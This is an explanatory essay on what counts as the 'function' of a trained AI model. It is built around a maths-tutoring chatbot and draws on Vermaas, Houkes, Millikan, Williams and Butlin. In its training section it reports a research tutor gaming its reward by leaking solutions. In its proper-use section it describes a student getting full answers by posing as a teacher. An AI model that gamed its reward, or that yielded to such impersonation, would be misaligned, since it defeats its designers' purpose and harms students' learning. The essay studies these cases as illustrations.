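# Explaining trained AI systems by their function: purpose, effect and behaviour

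## What counts as the function of a trained model

A trained AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the program scores well on some measure. Engineers choose the measure and the data but not the parameters, and they can learn very little from looking at the raw numbers. One way to explain such a model is to take it apart and try to find out what its internal pieces do. Another is to explain it by its function, meaning what it is for, what it brings about and how it behaves. Biologists explain the heart this way when they say it pumps blood, and engineers explain machines this way too. The word "function" is vague in all these uses, but the vagueness matters more than usual for trained models because their function is often most of what anyone knows about them.

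Suppose an AI tutor runs on a language model (a model that produces text) and chats with school students to help them with mathematics homework. What it does can be described in at least three ways. It produces hints, and these are its behaviour, meaning the outputs the model gives in response to what a student types. It also changes test scores. This is an effect, meaning something that the behaviour alters in the world around the model, and researchers can measure it. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm that picked the practice problems raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations in ten Taipei high schools. The tutor's makers also intend it to help students learn. This is its design purpose, the goal for which people build or deploy it. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), which announced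 a tutoring mode for the ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI gives the purpose as helping students "learn something—not just finish something".

A model's design purpose, behaviour and effect do not always match. A mathematics tutor may give excellent hints that students ignore, so their scores stay the same. Another tutor with the same design purpose may raise scores by drilling the exam format, while students learn little mathematics.

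### Three senses of "function" in engineering

Engineers have had this problem for a long time. Vermaas (2013), in *The coexistence of engineering meanings of function*, picks out three typical senses and ties each to a design method in which engineers use it. Pieter Vermaas is a philosopher of technology at Delft, and the three senses are these:

- Function as intended behaviour. Stone and Wood write functions as a verb and a noun, and treat them as operations on flows of material, energy and signals.
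- Function as the desired effect of behaviour, which Vermaas finds in Lind's work on modelling industrial plants.
- Function as the purpose for which people design the device, as in Gero's account of design.

An example from Vermaas's *Two models for philosophy of engineering* (2017) shows how much these senses differ. The function of a hair dryer is getting dry hair in Gero's sense, but transforming cold air and electricity into hot air in Stone and Wood's. The example leaves out Lind's sense, which would presumably give something in between, such as warm air carrying water off the hair. If someone leaves the dryer running on an empty bed, it still performs its function in Stone and Wood's sense but not in Gero's.

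Vermaas explains the spread by setting out the five concepts that a full description of a device would contain. The goal is the state of affairs that users want to reach. Actions are what they deliberately do with the device to reach it, and a series of these actions makes up a use plan. The function is the capacity of the device that makes those actions succeed. Behaviour is what physically happens in the device and between it and its surroundings, and structure is the device's physical make-up. A designer reasons from goal to structure, often going back to earlier steps to check. "Function" here means a capacity, which is narrower than any of the three senses and closest to Lind's usage.

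| Concept | Hair dryer | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dry hair | A student who can solve such problems unaided |
| Action | Switch it on, move it over the wet hair | Type in an attempt, ask for a hint, try the next step |
| Function (capacity) | To deliver a stream of hot air | To meet a wrong step with a hint that leaves the step to the student |
| Behaviour | Turns cold air and electricity into hot air | Turns the conversation so far into the next message |
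| Structure | Fan, heating element, casing | Parameters, written instructions to the model, surrounding software |

Vermaas's definitions fit the tutor less neatly than the dryer, because they are about physical and chemical capacities, and most of what matters in a tutor's structure is not material. Extending them to the tutor seems harmless, though, since *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) applies the same division between functional and structural characteristics to AI systems, and counts data sets and algorithms as "virtual" structure.

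A more serious difference is that nobody works out the tutor's parameters from its desired behaviour. The designer of a hair dryer picks a fan and a heating element so that the device will behave as required, and could defend each choice. For the tutor, people choose data and a measure, and training finds the parameters. An engineer can normally check what a device is for by consulting the designer's reasoning from behaviour to structure, but the tutor has no record of such reasoning.

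### Why engineers keep the ambiguity

Engineers have mostly not adopted separate words for purpose, effect and behaviour, though this would be the obvious way to avoid confusing them. Vermaas cites a 2008 survey in which Erden and colleagues compared 18 engineering proposals for describing functions and found that they were not all compatible. New proposals have continued to appear since then.

His explanation is that design methods take different shortcuts through the five concepts, and each shortcut gives "function" a meaning suited to the task. An engineer who wants to improve an existing hair dryer can ignore other ways of drying hair, and should treat the function as the intended behaviour, which is turning cold air into hot air. An engineer who wants a different kind of dryer should treat the function as the goal, which is dry hair, and look for any behaviour that achieves it. A more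 radical designer starts from what the user wants and how the user might get it, and decides only later what capacity a device would need.

Vermaas attributes engineers' use of one word for these several concepts to what all functional descriptions have in common. They connect goals to structures in terms that people from different disciplines can follow, and they keep designers from jumping straight to the solution they already know. The advice to "think about functions first" is useful partly because it doesn't specify which kind of function. Using a single word also lets its meaning shift gradually as a project moves from invention to refinement.

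In *Accepting Ambiguity of Engineering Functional Descriptions*, Vermaas (2011) describes a limit to this tolerance of ambiguity that is relevant to AI. Some devices, such as nuclear equipment, stay in use for more than twenty years, and the engineers who maintain or dismantle them are usually not the ones who designed them. These later engineers need descriptions they can understand without knowing the habits of a particular firm or period, so a fixed meaning is clearly better for them. Most people who evaluate a trained model are in a similar position. They did not build it, and they often have only a product description and the model's outputs to go on.

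In Vermaas's account, engineers are also supposed to shift between senses of "function" as the task demands. Claudia Eckert, a design researcher at the Open University, found their usage less consistent in an experiment reported in *That which is not form* (Eckert, 2013). Twenty graduate mechanical engineers, with between one and thirty years of experience, each had up to an hour to analyse a hydraulic pump from an off-road vehicle and identify its functions. Eleven handled the pump itself and nine worked from a maintenance drawing. The engineers named 11.3 functions on average, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 17. All agreed that the main function was pumping oil, but twelve described it in concrete phrases such as conveying fluid or providing pressure, while six used abstract ones such as converting mechanical into hydraulic energy.

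The engineers' definitions of "function" varied as much. Some defined it as a purpose and some as a transformation of inputs into outputs, while many gave only the grammatical rule that a function needs a verb and a noun. None of the 20 separated function from behaviour when discussing the pump, not even those who had defined function as a goal. Some then had trouble with unwanted behaviour, and so with parts that only prevent it, such as a pin that stops a cylinder from slipping out of line and causing a leak.

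Eckert hypothesised that an engineer's notion of function strongly influences the analysis, and the experiment neither proved nor disproved this. The sample was also unusual, since all but one of the engineers were native German speakers and all had recently trained or were teaching at Karlsruhe. Eckert remarks that the German verb *funktionieren* means "to work", whereas English speakers more readily associate function with purpose, so the engineers may have merged function with behaviour partly because they spoke German. The variation between their lists is harder to attribute to language. The engineers shared a training and analysed the same pump, yet the longest list was many times the length of the shortest.

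### Technical function, mathematical function and training objective

"Technical function" here means what a made thing is for or is supposed to do. It is easy to confuse with two related ideas.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A trained model is a function in this sense. A language model maps a stretch of text to a probability for each word or word-piece that might come next. A complete table of that mapping would settle nearly every question about the tutor's behaviour, but not what the tutor is for. Kitamura and Mizoguchi, engineers cited by Vermaas, point out that the same heat exchanger can be a heater or a radiator, depending on the system around it. The same is true of language models. OpenAI launched study mode by writing instructions for the model, with no new training, and students can switch it on and off mid-conversation, so the same mapping serves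 both a tutor that holds back answers and a general assistant that supplies them.

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve, while the design purpose is what people want from the model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, regardless of its score in training. How far the objective and the purpose can diverge depends on the kind of training, and a modern AI tutor usually goes through more than one kind.

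In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. A model that does this well can continue almost any kind of text, including solved mathematics problems. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, note that the training text is heavily weighted towards questions followed immediately by their answers, which is one reason why language models answer by default and teach badly.

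Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as transcripts of teachers talking with students. A model trained on these transcripts picks up a tutor's manner but, according to earlier work that Macina and colleagues cite, also loses some of its ability to solve problems.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples for the model to copy. The model produces a reply or a whole conversation, a procedure gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly reward single replies for being immediately helpful, so a tutoring model gets a lower reward for asking a question that helps the student only four turns later.

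An obvious improvement is to reward the tutor for what the student learns. An earlier system, TutorRL, did so with a simulated student, itself a language model, which had to solve the tutored problem after the conversation. The tutor's words were still in front of it, so the cheapest way to raise the reward was to tell it the answer, and the developers had to add a penalty for telling. Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their simulated student faces a new variant of the problem, with the tutor's messages hidden, and can draw only on what it wrote itself. If *b* is its success rate before the conversation and *a* the rate after, an improvement has the value

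(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A student who goes from 40% to 70% earns the tutor 0.5, before a discount for long-windedness.

Giving the answer no longer increased the tutor's reward, but when the researchers trained it on this reward alone, it still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, because nothing in the reward penalized doing so. Its simulated gain was the same as the finished version's. The researchers had to add two pass-or-fail conditions, that everything the tutor states is correct and that it does not give the solution away. The finished tutor also changed in ways that nobody had written into the reward. It more than doubled its requests for students to justify a step, and it largely stopped withdrawing support as a student improves, a practice whose benefit lies beyond a single conversation.

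*PEARL* (2026), another project for training tutors, has the same purpose but trains on a different score. A second model judges each whole conversation on eight criteria, including accuracy, leaked answers and Socratic guidance (teaching by questions). One design purpose therefore has three training objectives here, and a tutor could score higher on at least one of them by defeating that purpose. The gains in these experiments were also made by a language model playing the student, and whether they carry over to children is a separate question about effects.

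### Explanation without taking the model apart

Mechanistic decomposition explains a model by identifying its internal parts, what each does and how they interact. Researchers look for features and circuits. Features are patterns of activity inside the network that track something specific, such as a missing minus sign. Circuits are connected groups of parts that together carry out a step of the computation. A functional explanation of a model doesn't use features or circuits.

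A description of a model's behaviour can leave open how the model produces it. Suppose an AI tutor reliably sends students back to the right line whenever they drop a minus sign. It may work the problem out itself and compare the results, or it may react to how a common mistake looks. If both processes would produce the same hints, we can't tell from the hints which one the tutor uses. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the tutor will handle a mistake it has never encountered.

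An investigator can still study the model's outputs across many inputs, its training data and training objective, the documents in which designers state what they want, and the measured effects on students. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, give some reason to call what the investigator learns understanding. For them, understanding an artefact means being able to recognise how to reach a practical aim by using it, and a teacher who knows when the tutor helps and when to turn it off has that ability. They also require designers to get the artefact's physical structure to produce what the aim requires. By that standard, the builders of a trained model seem to be in an odd position, because they can get the structure they need without being able to say how it works.

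None of this evidence decides by itself which statement of the tutor's technical function is the right one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, takes the function of an AI system to be what people designed it to do, and adds that one can state it broadly or narrowly. That already favours the designers over other candidates. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several of these from the philosophy of artefacts, and the debate about trained models comes down to four accounts:

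- On the intentional account, the tutor is for helping students learn because its designers built it, or its users take it up, with that goal.
- On the selection account, its function is whatever past effect explains why training kept the dispositions it now has.
- On the causal-role account, its function is what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system that contains it, as a spam filter contributes to an email service and a tutor to a school's ability to teach algebra.
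- On the predictive account, the tutor aims at whatever goal best predicts its behaviour when an observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach that philosophers call the intentional stance.

A tutoring model that simply gives students the answers goes against its designers' intentions, but it may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on whether its function is defined by what the designers intended or by what training rewarded.

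## Function as what designers and users intend

An AI tutor exists because some people wanted students to get help with mathematics and built it for that purpose. Almost everything people make similarly exists because of somebody's plan, so it is natural to look to that plan to find out what the thing is for. The intentional account of function is based on this reasoning.

The account's strongest case is a new device that doesn't work. Suppose an inventor builds a can opener on a novel principle and it fails to open cans. It has no successful ancestors and contributes nothing to the kitchen, yet it is still for opening cans, presumably because the inventor built it to open them. Even Ruth Millikan, whose theory derives functions from a history of selection, gives intentions a role here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she holds that intentions have an evolved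 function of their own, which is to bring about what people intend, and that the novel can opener gets its function from the intention behind it. An early AI tutor that has never taught anyone anything can be for teaching in the same way.

Plans can also explain why one object has different functions on different occasions. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give the example of aspirin, which people take occasionally in a high dose for pain and daily in a low dose to prevent blood clots. The tablets are the same, but the goals and actions differ, so a tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other. ChatGPT is a close parallel, since students can switch its study mode on and off.

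In the simplest form of this account, an artefact has a function if its designer "believes or hopes" that it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose (Neander 1991). A person who knocks in a nail with a shoe thereby gives the heel the function of hammering. This condition is so easy to meet that a product with many makers and users can have several functions. The tutor's engineers may hope that it teaches algebra, its sales staff that it keeps customers subscribed, and a student that it gets the worksheet finished. Houkes and Vermaas point out in *Technical Functions* (2010) that any intentional theory must specify whose intentions count, and which of those people's many wishes and beliefs.

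### The ICE theory

Wybo Houkes, a philosopher of technology at Eindhoven, and Pieter Vermaas base their own account of function on the use plan, a set of actions that would achieve users' goals. Engineers usually describe designing as turning a required function into a description of a device that performs it. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) add an earlier stage, in which designers specify the users' goals and work out the plan. The actions typically involve some object, which may not exist yet.

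People can therefore design without producing a new object, as OpenAI did with study mode. A teacher who hands out a sheet on how to revise with an ordinary chatbot is also designing, in this sense. *Use plans*, a chapter on the approach, adds that one can judge such plans by their effectiveness and efficiency, so one can criticise a teacher's sheet on the same grounds as an engineer's manual.

The ICE theory, named for intention, causal role and evolution, states when someone has good grounds for ascribing a function to an object. That person can be a designer or a user. The ascription is relative to a use plan and to what Houkes and Vermaas call an account, roughly the knowledge or evidence to which the person can appeal. The conditions are these:

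- I (intention). The person believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- C (causal role). The person can justify both beliefs from the account.
- E (evolution). The person has passed the plan on to others and vouched for the beliefs, or else has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

The last condition, "evolution", consists of people telling one another how to use things. It matters because a plan's designers have selected the object for a role in the plan and communicated that role to users. Houkes and Vermaas use this history to distinguish a car's function of transporting people from other things it does, such as making noise and polluting.

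Condition C requires justified beliefs but not true ones, so a person with good evidence can ascribe a function to a device that later turns out to lack the capacity. The theory also specifies only when somebody is entitled to ascribe a function to the tutor. It doesn't identify a function that the tutor would have regardless of anyone's plans.

### Checking the tutor against the conditions

For the tutor, the relevant capacity is again to respond to a wrong step with a hint that leaves the student to work out the correct one, and the plan's goal is for the student to be able to solve such problems without help.

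Outsiders can find evidence of whether the developers believe that the tutor has this capacity. A specification that describes the hints suggests that they do, as do the written instructions to the model, though both might express hope more than belief. Internal test reports are better evidence because they record what the developers knew when they released the product. If a company's tests showed its tutor giving away most solutions, as one version of Macina and colleagues' tutor did, and the company released it unchanged, the company could hardly claim to believe that the tutor reliably holds back answers.

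The developers must also believe that the hints are part of why the plan works. A design document might explain how a hint makes students do the step themselves, and why this helps them later. But developers can lack this belief even when the tutor succeeds. If they attribute their results to an algorithm that picks the practice problems, like the one in the Taipei trial, those results give them reason to ascribe a function to the algorithm but not to the hints. They might have included the hints only because customers expect a chat window.

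Condition C is harder for the tutor's developers to meet than for most engineers. They can't argue from the tutor's parameters as the designer of a hair dryer can from the fan and the heating element, so they have to test it, and what they test it on limits what they can justify. Conversations with simulated students can support the belief that the tutor gives hints without answers, but are much weaker support for the belief that children learn from the hints. To justify that belief, the developers need a trial in which some students get the hints and others don't. If both groups then did equally well on their own, the developers would lose much of their justification, even though their intentions had not changed. On Neander's simpler version, the result would not change the tutor's function.

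Most of the evidence for condition E is public, including the product announcement, the guide for teachers and the text on the screen. A student who has read these and reasonably trusts them can meet all the conditions without knowing what a language model is.

Hidden purposes are harder for the ICE theory to handle. Suppose the company's managers want students to become dependent on the tutor so that families keep paying. Dependence isn't part of the plan that students receive, so it isn't a function relative to that plan. But the managers have their own plan, and if they have explained it to each other and have data to support it, they seem to meet every condition for dependence to be a function relative to that plan. An internal memo could then be evidence of a function that no student has heard of. The ICE theory gives no way to rank the two functions by sincerity or merit, only a way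 to identify which plan each belongs to.

### Artefacts that never work

Some artefacts have never been able to do what they are for. The philosopher Beth Preston calls their functions phantom functions, and the usual example is a fertility talisman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such objects as a serious problem for theories that leave intentions out, because those theories tie function to successful performance and the talisman never succeeds. A defender of such a theory could perhaps accept that a failed prototype has no function, but this is much less plausible for talismans, amulets and useless medicines, which people have kept making for a purpose. The simple intentional account has no difficulty with the talisman, since people make it to ensure fertility.

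The ICE theory gives a less straightforward answer because of condition C. A villager may be able to justify believing in the talisman relative to a tradition that everyone nearby trusts, but a doctor with access to medical evidence cannot. Whether this result is satisfactory depends on what counts as an account. If any tradition counts, condition C excludes very little, but if only good science counts, the talisman loses its function.

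AI systems can raise the same problem as magic. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that debates about their ethics often skip the question of whether they do. Suppose a company sells the tutor with a feature advertised as detecting boredom from typing speed, but typing speed carries no information about boredom. If the company has test data showing this, it can't justifiably ascribe the function of detecting boredom to the feature. A school that has seen only the brochure might be able to, because it has received a plan and apparently credible testimony. The buyer could then justifiably ascribe a function that the maker can't, which sounds odd but seems a fair description of a successful fraud. The school would lose its justification as soon as it saw the data.

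### Users who find other uses

The intentional account assigns too many functions when users repurpose a product. Suppose a student finds that the tutor will write out a full solution for anyone who claims to be a teacher checking an answer key. By Neander's standard, the tutor now has the function of doing that student's homework. The ICE theory doesn't rule this out either, once the student has tested the trick and explained it to classmates.

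Houkes and Vermaas accept results of this kind. They count Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the telephone to help the hard-of-hearing, as a designer of the telephone. They also count the engineers who adapted it for general communication and the parents who use one to listen in on a sleeping child.

Houkes and Vermaas deny that all use plans have equal standing. They define proper use as carrying out a plan that has become socially established, typically because recognised designers made it and passed it on. A car can be used to ram a shop front, but nobody would say that cars are for this, and product warranties often exclude improper use. For the tutor, comparable evidence would include the terms of service, the school's homework rules and the company's reaction to the trick. If the company changes the tutor to stop the trick from working, the student's plan has no official standing,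 however popular it becomes.

What counts as proper use can differ from place to place. Houkes and Vermaas give the example of the Rhine, whose proper use is industrial cooling along stretches where swimming is banned and swimming along others. Similarly, one school might adopt the tutor to give hints, while another adopts the same software to produce answer keys for its staff. On this view, there is no further fact about which school has understood the tutor correctly.

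The distinction between proper and other uses creates some difficulty for the intentional account. The student intends to get answers just as sincerely as the developers intend to withhold them, so we cannot tell from intentions alone which use is proper. Houkes and Vermaas base the distinction on institutions, meaning the recognised roles and rules that give some people's plans more weight than others'. That seems right for a tutor in a school, where there are plenty of rules. It helps less with a new kind of product whose designers have no settled authority and whose users are still working out what to do with it.

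### Models released for no particular use

Houkes and Vermaas noted in 2009 that devices with ever more features, such as mobile phones, figure in many use plans, "or none clearly". Language models are a more extreme case. A company that releases one for others to build on may not know whether they will use it to tutor children or draft contracts. The company believes the model can continue text and answer questions, but it has no plan for using this capacity to achieve one particular goal.

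One could conclude that the model has no technical function until somebody deploys it. A less drastic reading is that its makers give other developers a plan for using it, which is to add instructions or further training and build it into a product. Under that plan, the model's function is to be adaptable. This is a function in the same way that flour is for baking, but it determines very little about how the model should behave. For example, giving away the solution is a fault in the tutor, but another developer may need the underlying model to do exactly that.

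A company can also find it convenient to separate a model from the product built on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts a dispute over Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral "backend model" because it was technically separate from the database. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because of differences in privacy law.

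The defence looks weak as a claim about function under the ICE theory. If Clearview selected the algorithm for a plan in which customers identify people from their faces, the algorithm has a function relative to that plan, even if an engineer could easily detach it from the database. "Neutral" would better describe an algorithm that someone else had published for no particular use, and only until Clearview gave it a role.

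### Components that nobody planned

Engineers ascribe functions to the parts of a system as well as to the whole, and for trained models this raises a difficulty that doesn't arise for aspirin or telephones. Clint Hurshman raised it in "Do opaque algorithms have functions?" (*Synthese*, 2024). The philosopher Iwan Williams summarises the argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the abstract of a talk given at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) conference in July 2026. According to Williams, Hurshman holds that the components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

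Condition I of the ICE theory fails here. Suppose some group of units inside the tutor responds to missing minus signs. Nobody at the company believes that the group has this capacity, because nobody put it there or has noticed it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) emphasises that how people train a network is not mysterious, and that students in a first course often write the central algorithm themselves. The tutor's engineers therefore have well-founded beliefs about the procedure that produced the component, but none about the component itself.

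With ordinary devices, we tend to need the use plan to explain the whole rather than the components. In *The physical connection* (2006), Vermaas tested the ICE theory against the engineering view that artefacts have their functions because of their physical structure, and found that the theory could reproduce this view for components but not for whole artefacts. An engineer who knows how a hair dryer is built can work out what the heating element contributes without considering how people use the dryer. To say what the dryer is for, the engineer needs to know what people do with it. The tutor's use plan is easy to find, but nobody can read its structure.

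Williams replies that intentions can give components their functions indirectly. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict the next word. A component has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

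The example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures resistant to fracture. The Romans had no way of conceiving of these structures. Williams argues that forming them was nonetheless the minerals' function, because this is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted, a concrete that withstands the sea. The analogy with training is close, because the builders presumably didn't add the minerals to the mix, just as engineers don't add a minus-sign detector to a network. The 2017 study that Williams cites, by Jackson and colleagues, traces the minerals to reactions between water and rock.

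This kind of ignorance is also common in engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel that building anything relies on processes the builder neither designed nor understands. If a part could have a function only when its maker understood the mechanism, parts of many things besides neural networks would have no function.

Williams uses these functions to determine what a model's internal states represent, for instance whether a pattern of activity stands for grapefruits or only for the word "grapefruit". On a common philosophical view, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. The function has to set a standard for what the state should do, because otherwise the state could never misrepresent anything. Other philosophers derive that standard from what training selected. Williams objects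 that researchers who study a model's internals usually want to predict and repair failures in the tasks people use it for now, and that training may have selected for something else.

This makes a component's function depend on how people use the system, which sometimes has strange consequences. For example, part of the tutor's network might compute the final answer to a problem. In study mode, that part might help the tutor check a student's work, and with study mode off, it might supply the answer to the student. Its function would then change when the student clicked a button, even though the parameters stayed the same. This is tolerable for functions, since an aspirin tablet's function also depends on how it is used. It is harder to accept if functions also determine what internal states represent, because the meaning of a pattern of activity might then depend on the user's purposes.

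Williams's definition, as the abstract states it, also lets any user give a system a deployment function simply by using it to do something, without having to justify or communicate the plan. A component that helps the tutor withhold solutions then serves the teacher's purpose and obstructs the student's, and the definition does not rank the two purposes. To support a verdict that the component has failed, the definition probably needs something like Houkes and Vermaas's notion of proper use.

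The concrete example doesn't establish everything Williams needs, but it makes one part of Hurshman's conclusion hard to defend, at least as Williams reports it. The missing beliefs are missing only for now. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes methods of mechanistic decomposition that could supply them. A researcher who found the minus-sign detector, showed how it helps the tutor give good hints and published the finding could apparently meet all the ICE conditions. Williams would say that the detector had its function all along, like the Roman minerals. The ICE theory implies only that nobody was entitled to ascribe the function before. This difference is small for most practical purposes, since someone repairing the tutor can't use an undiscovered function.

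Hurshman's argument, as Williams presents it, concerns components, so it does not undermine the function of the tutor as a whole. The tutor's developers can have justified beliefs about what the whole system does without having any about what its parts do. Their justification is narrower than usual, though. The designer of a hair dryer can explain why it should also work in a cold bathroom where nobody has tested it. The tutor's developers have seen it give good hints for the mistakes they tried, but they have little evidence about how it handles very different ones. On Williams's account, component functions are also only as definite as the system's function, so if a model has no settled deployment function, as when its makers release it for others to build on, its components have no settled functions either.

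## Function as what training selected for

A model released for no particular use may have no settled deployment function, but training still strengthened some of its dispositions and weakened others. Similarly, hearts and kidneys have functions even though nobody planned them. Many philosophers of biology explain these functions by how the organs came to be there, and several have extended this explanation to machines that learn.

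### Functions without a designer

The philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its simplest form in 1973. The function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Designed things can also meet the conditions. A hair dryer, for example, has a heating element because the element heats air. Intention is therefore only one way an effect can explain why something is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and reads much of the later literature as refining the article's account.

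The formula needed refining because it counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which gas leaking from a hose poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons repairers, but that is hardly its function.

Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions is stricter. *In Defense of Proper Functions* gives a rough version, in which an item can get a proper function in either of two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and exist partly because those items had that effect. Or it may be the product of another device whose proper function is to bring about that effect by making such things. Hearts qualify in the first way. The leak doesn't qualify in either way, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks and no device has the function of producing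 it.

This gives a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intention. A deformed heart that has never pumped is still supposed to pump, because it descends from hearts that did and exists because they did. An item can also have a function of the second kind and fail to perform it. Millikan points out that the device that produces such items sometimes works under abnormal conditions, and its products may then be unable to perform their functions from the start.

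Millikan (2021) presents proper functions as one useful notion of function among several, and calls it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of "function".

### Training as selection

In pretraining, the measure of how bad a prediction was is called the loss. Usually it is the negative logarithm of *p*, the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −ln *p*

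If *p* was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and raising *p* to 0.9 would bring it down to about 0.11. The training program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

It then repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

The tutor is disposed to continue "3*x* = 12, so *x* =" with "4". The model had no such disposition at the start of training, when its parameters were random. Some updates strengthened the disposition because it made pages of algebra easier to predict. Later updates left it in place for the same reason, and would have weakened it if it had raised the loss. The disposition is there because it lowers the loss, and the lower loss is a result of its being there, as Wright's formula requires. Its selected function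 is whatever it did that lowered the loss.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say much the same about the parameters themselves, whose function they take to depend on their role in minimising the loss. Butlin sets out the parallel with evolution in general terms, and it carries over to the tutor like this:

| Element | Natural selection | Training the tutor |
|---|---|---|
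| What changes | A population | One model |
| Features that persist or disappear | Traits of organisms | Dispositions, combinations of parameters |
| Input | The conditions a generation faces | A stretch of text or a student's message |
| Output | What the organisms do | A predicted word or a reply |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Loss or reward |

Unlike natural selection, training involves no reproduction. The same model persists and changes, so its dispositions don't meet Millikan's first condition, which requires them to be copies of earlier ones. On Justin Garson's more general theory, selection can give things functions without reproduction. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, calls such functions "persistence functions". Nicholas Shea, whom Butlin follows, counts learning from feedback as a second source of functions alongside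 natural selection, because both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial disanalogy between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training moves the parameters in the direction of lower loss. They conclude that this difference doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimisation process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

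The conclusion seems right, but there is a more direct reason for it. Wright's formula is about why a thing is there, and the answer can cite the thing's effects wherever the candidates came from. If useful mutations had come up more often than chance would predict, hearts would have evolved sooner, but they would still be there because they pump blood.

Because training updates are directed, their timing differs slightly from that of natural selection. Selection can favour a mutation only after it has had an effect, whereas an update is based on a calculation of what a small change would do. A disposition that appeared in the last few updates therefore has hardly any past performance that could give it a function.

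A bigger limitation is that training selects only among things that affected the loss. The tutor will respond in some way to a student who writes out proofs in rhyming Welsh, but that way of responding probably never affected a training update. If so, it is a by-product, like the thump of the heart, and has no selected function.

### From functions to goals

The heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin, a philosopher, wanted to know what kind of history gives a whole system a goal, and so makes it an agent in a minimal sense. He starts from three criteria that Fred Dretske proposed for when a type of output counts as action:

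1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because the pellets turn out to be good to eat.

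AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's criteria. It learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and it presumably has some internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas. Training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal, so Butlin concludes that the criteria are too weak and looks for what is missing in the way AlexNet learned.

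AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the system's outputs don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only the reward, and the next input depends partly on the system's last action. To do well, the system has to learn both which action brings the most immediate reward and which actions lead to situations where more reward is available.

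Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, training moves this estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. If a tutor learned this way, asking a student a question might earn nothing at once but lead to a situation in which the best next move has an estimated value of 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 and an old estimate of 0.3, the result is 0 + 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42, so the estimated value of asking goes up. Credit for a later success passes back in this way to the steps that made it possible.

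Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his view, an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs selectively. The learning process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and it must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. This excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. It also excludes a program that plans a route with a map its programmers supplied, because that involves no learning. A system that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of past learning.

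The strength of this argument depends on Butlin's starting assumption that AlexNet is not an agent. Someone willing to call AlexNet a very simple agent has less reason to give up Dretske's criteria. Butlin also leaves it to later work to check that the account gives sensible results for animals and plants. The two kinds of learning differ whether or not AlexNet is an agent, and the difference matters for language models because most now go through both.

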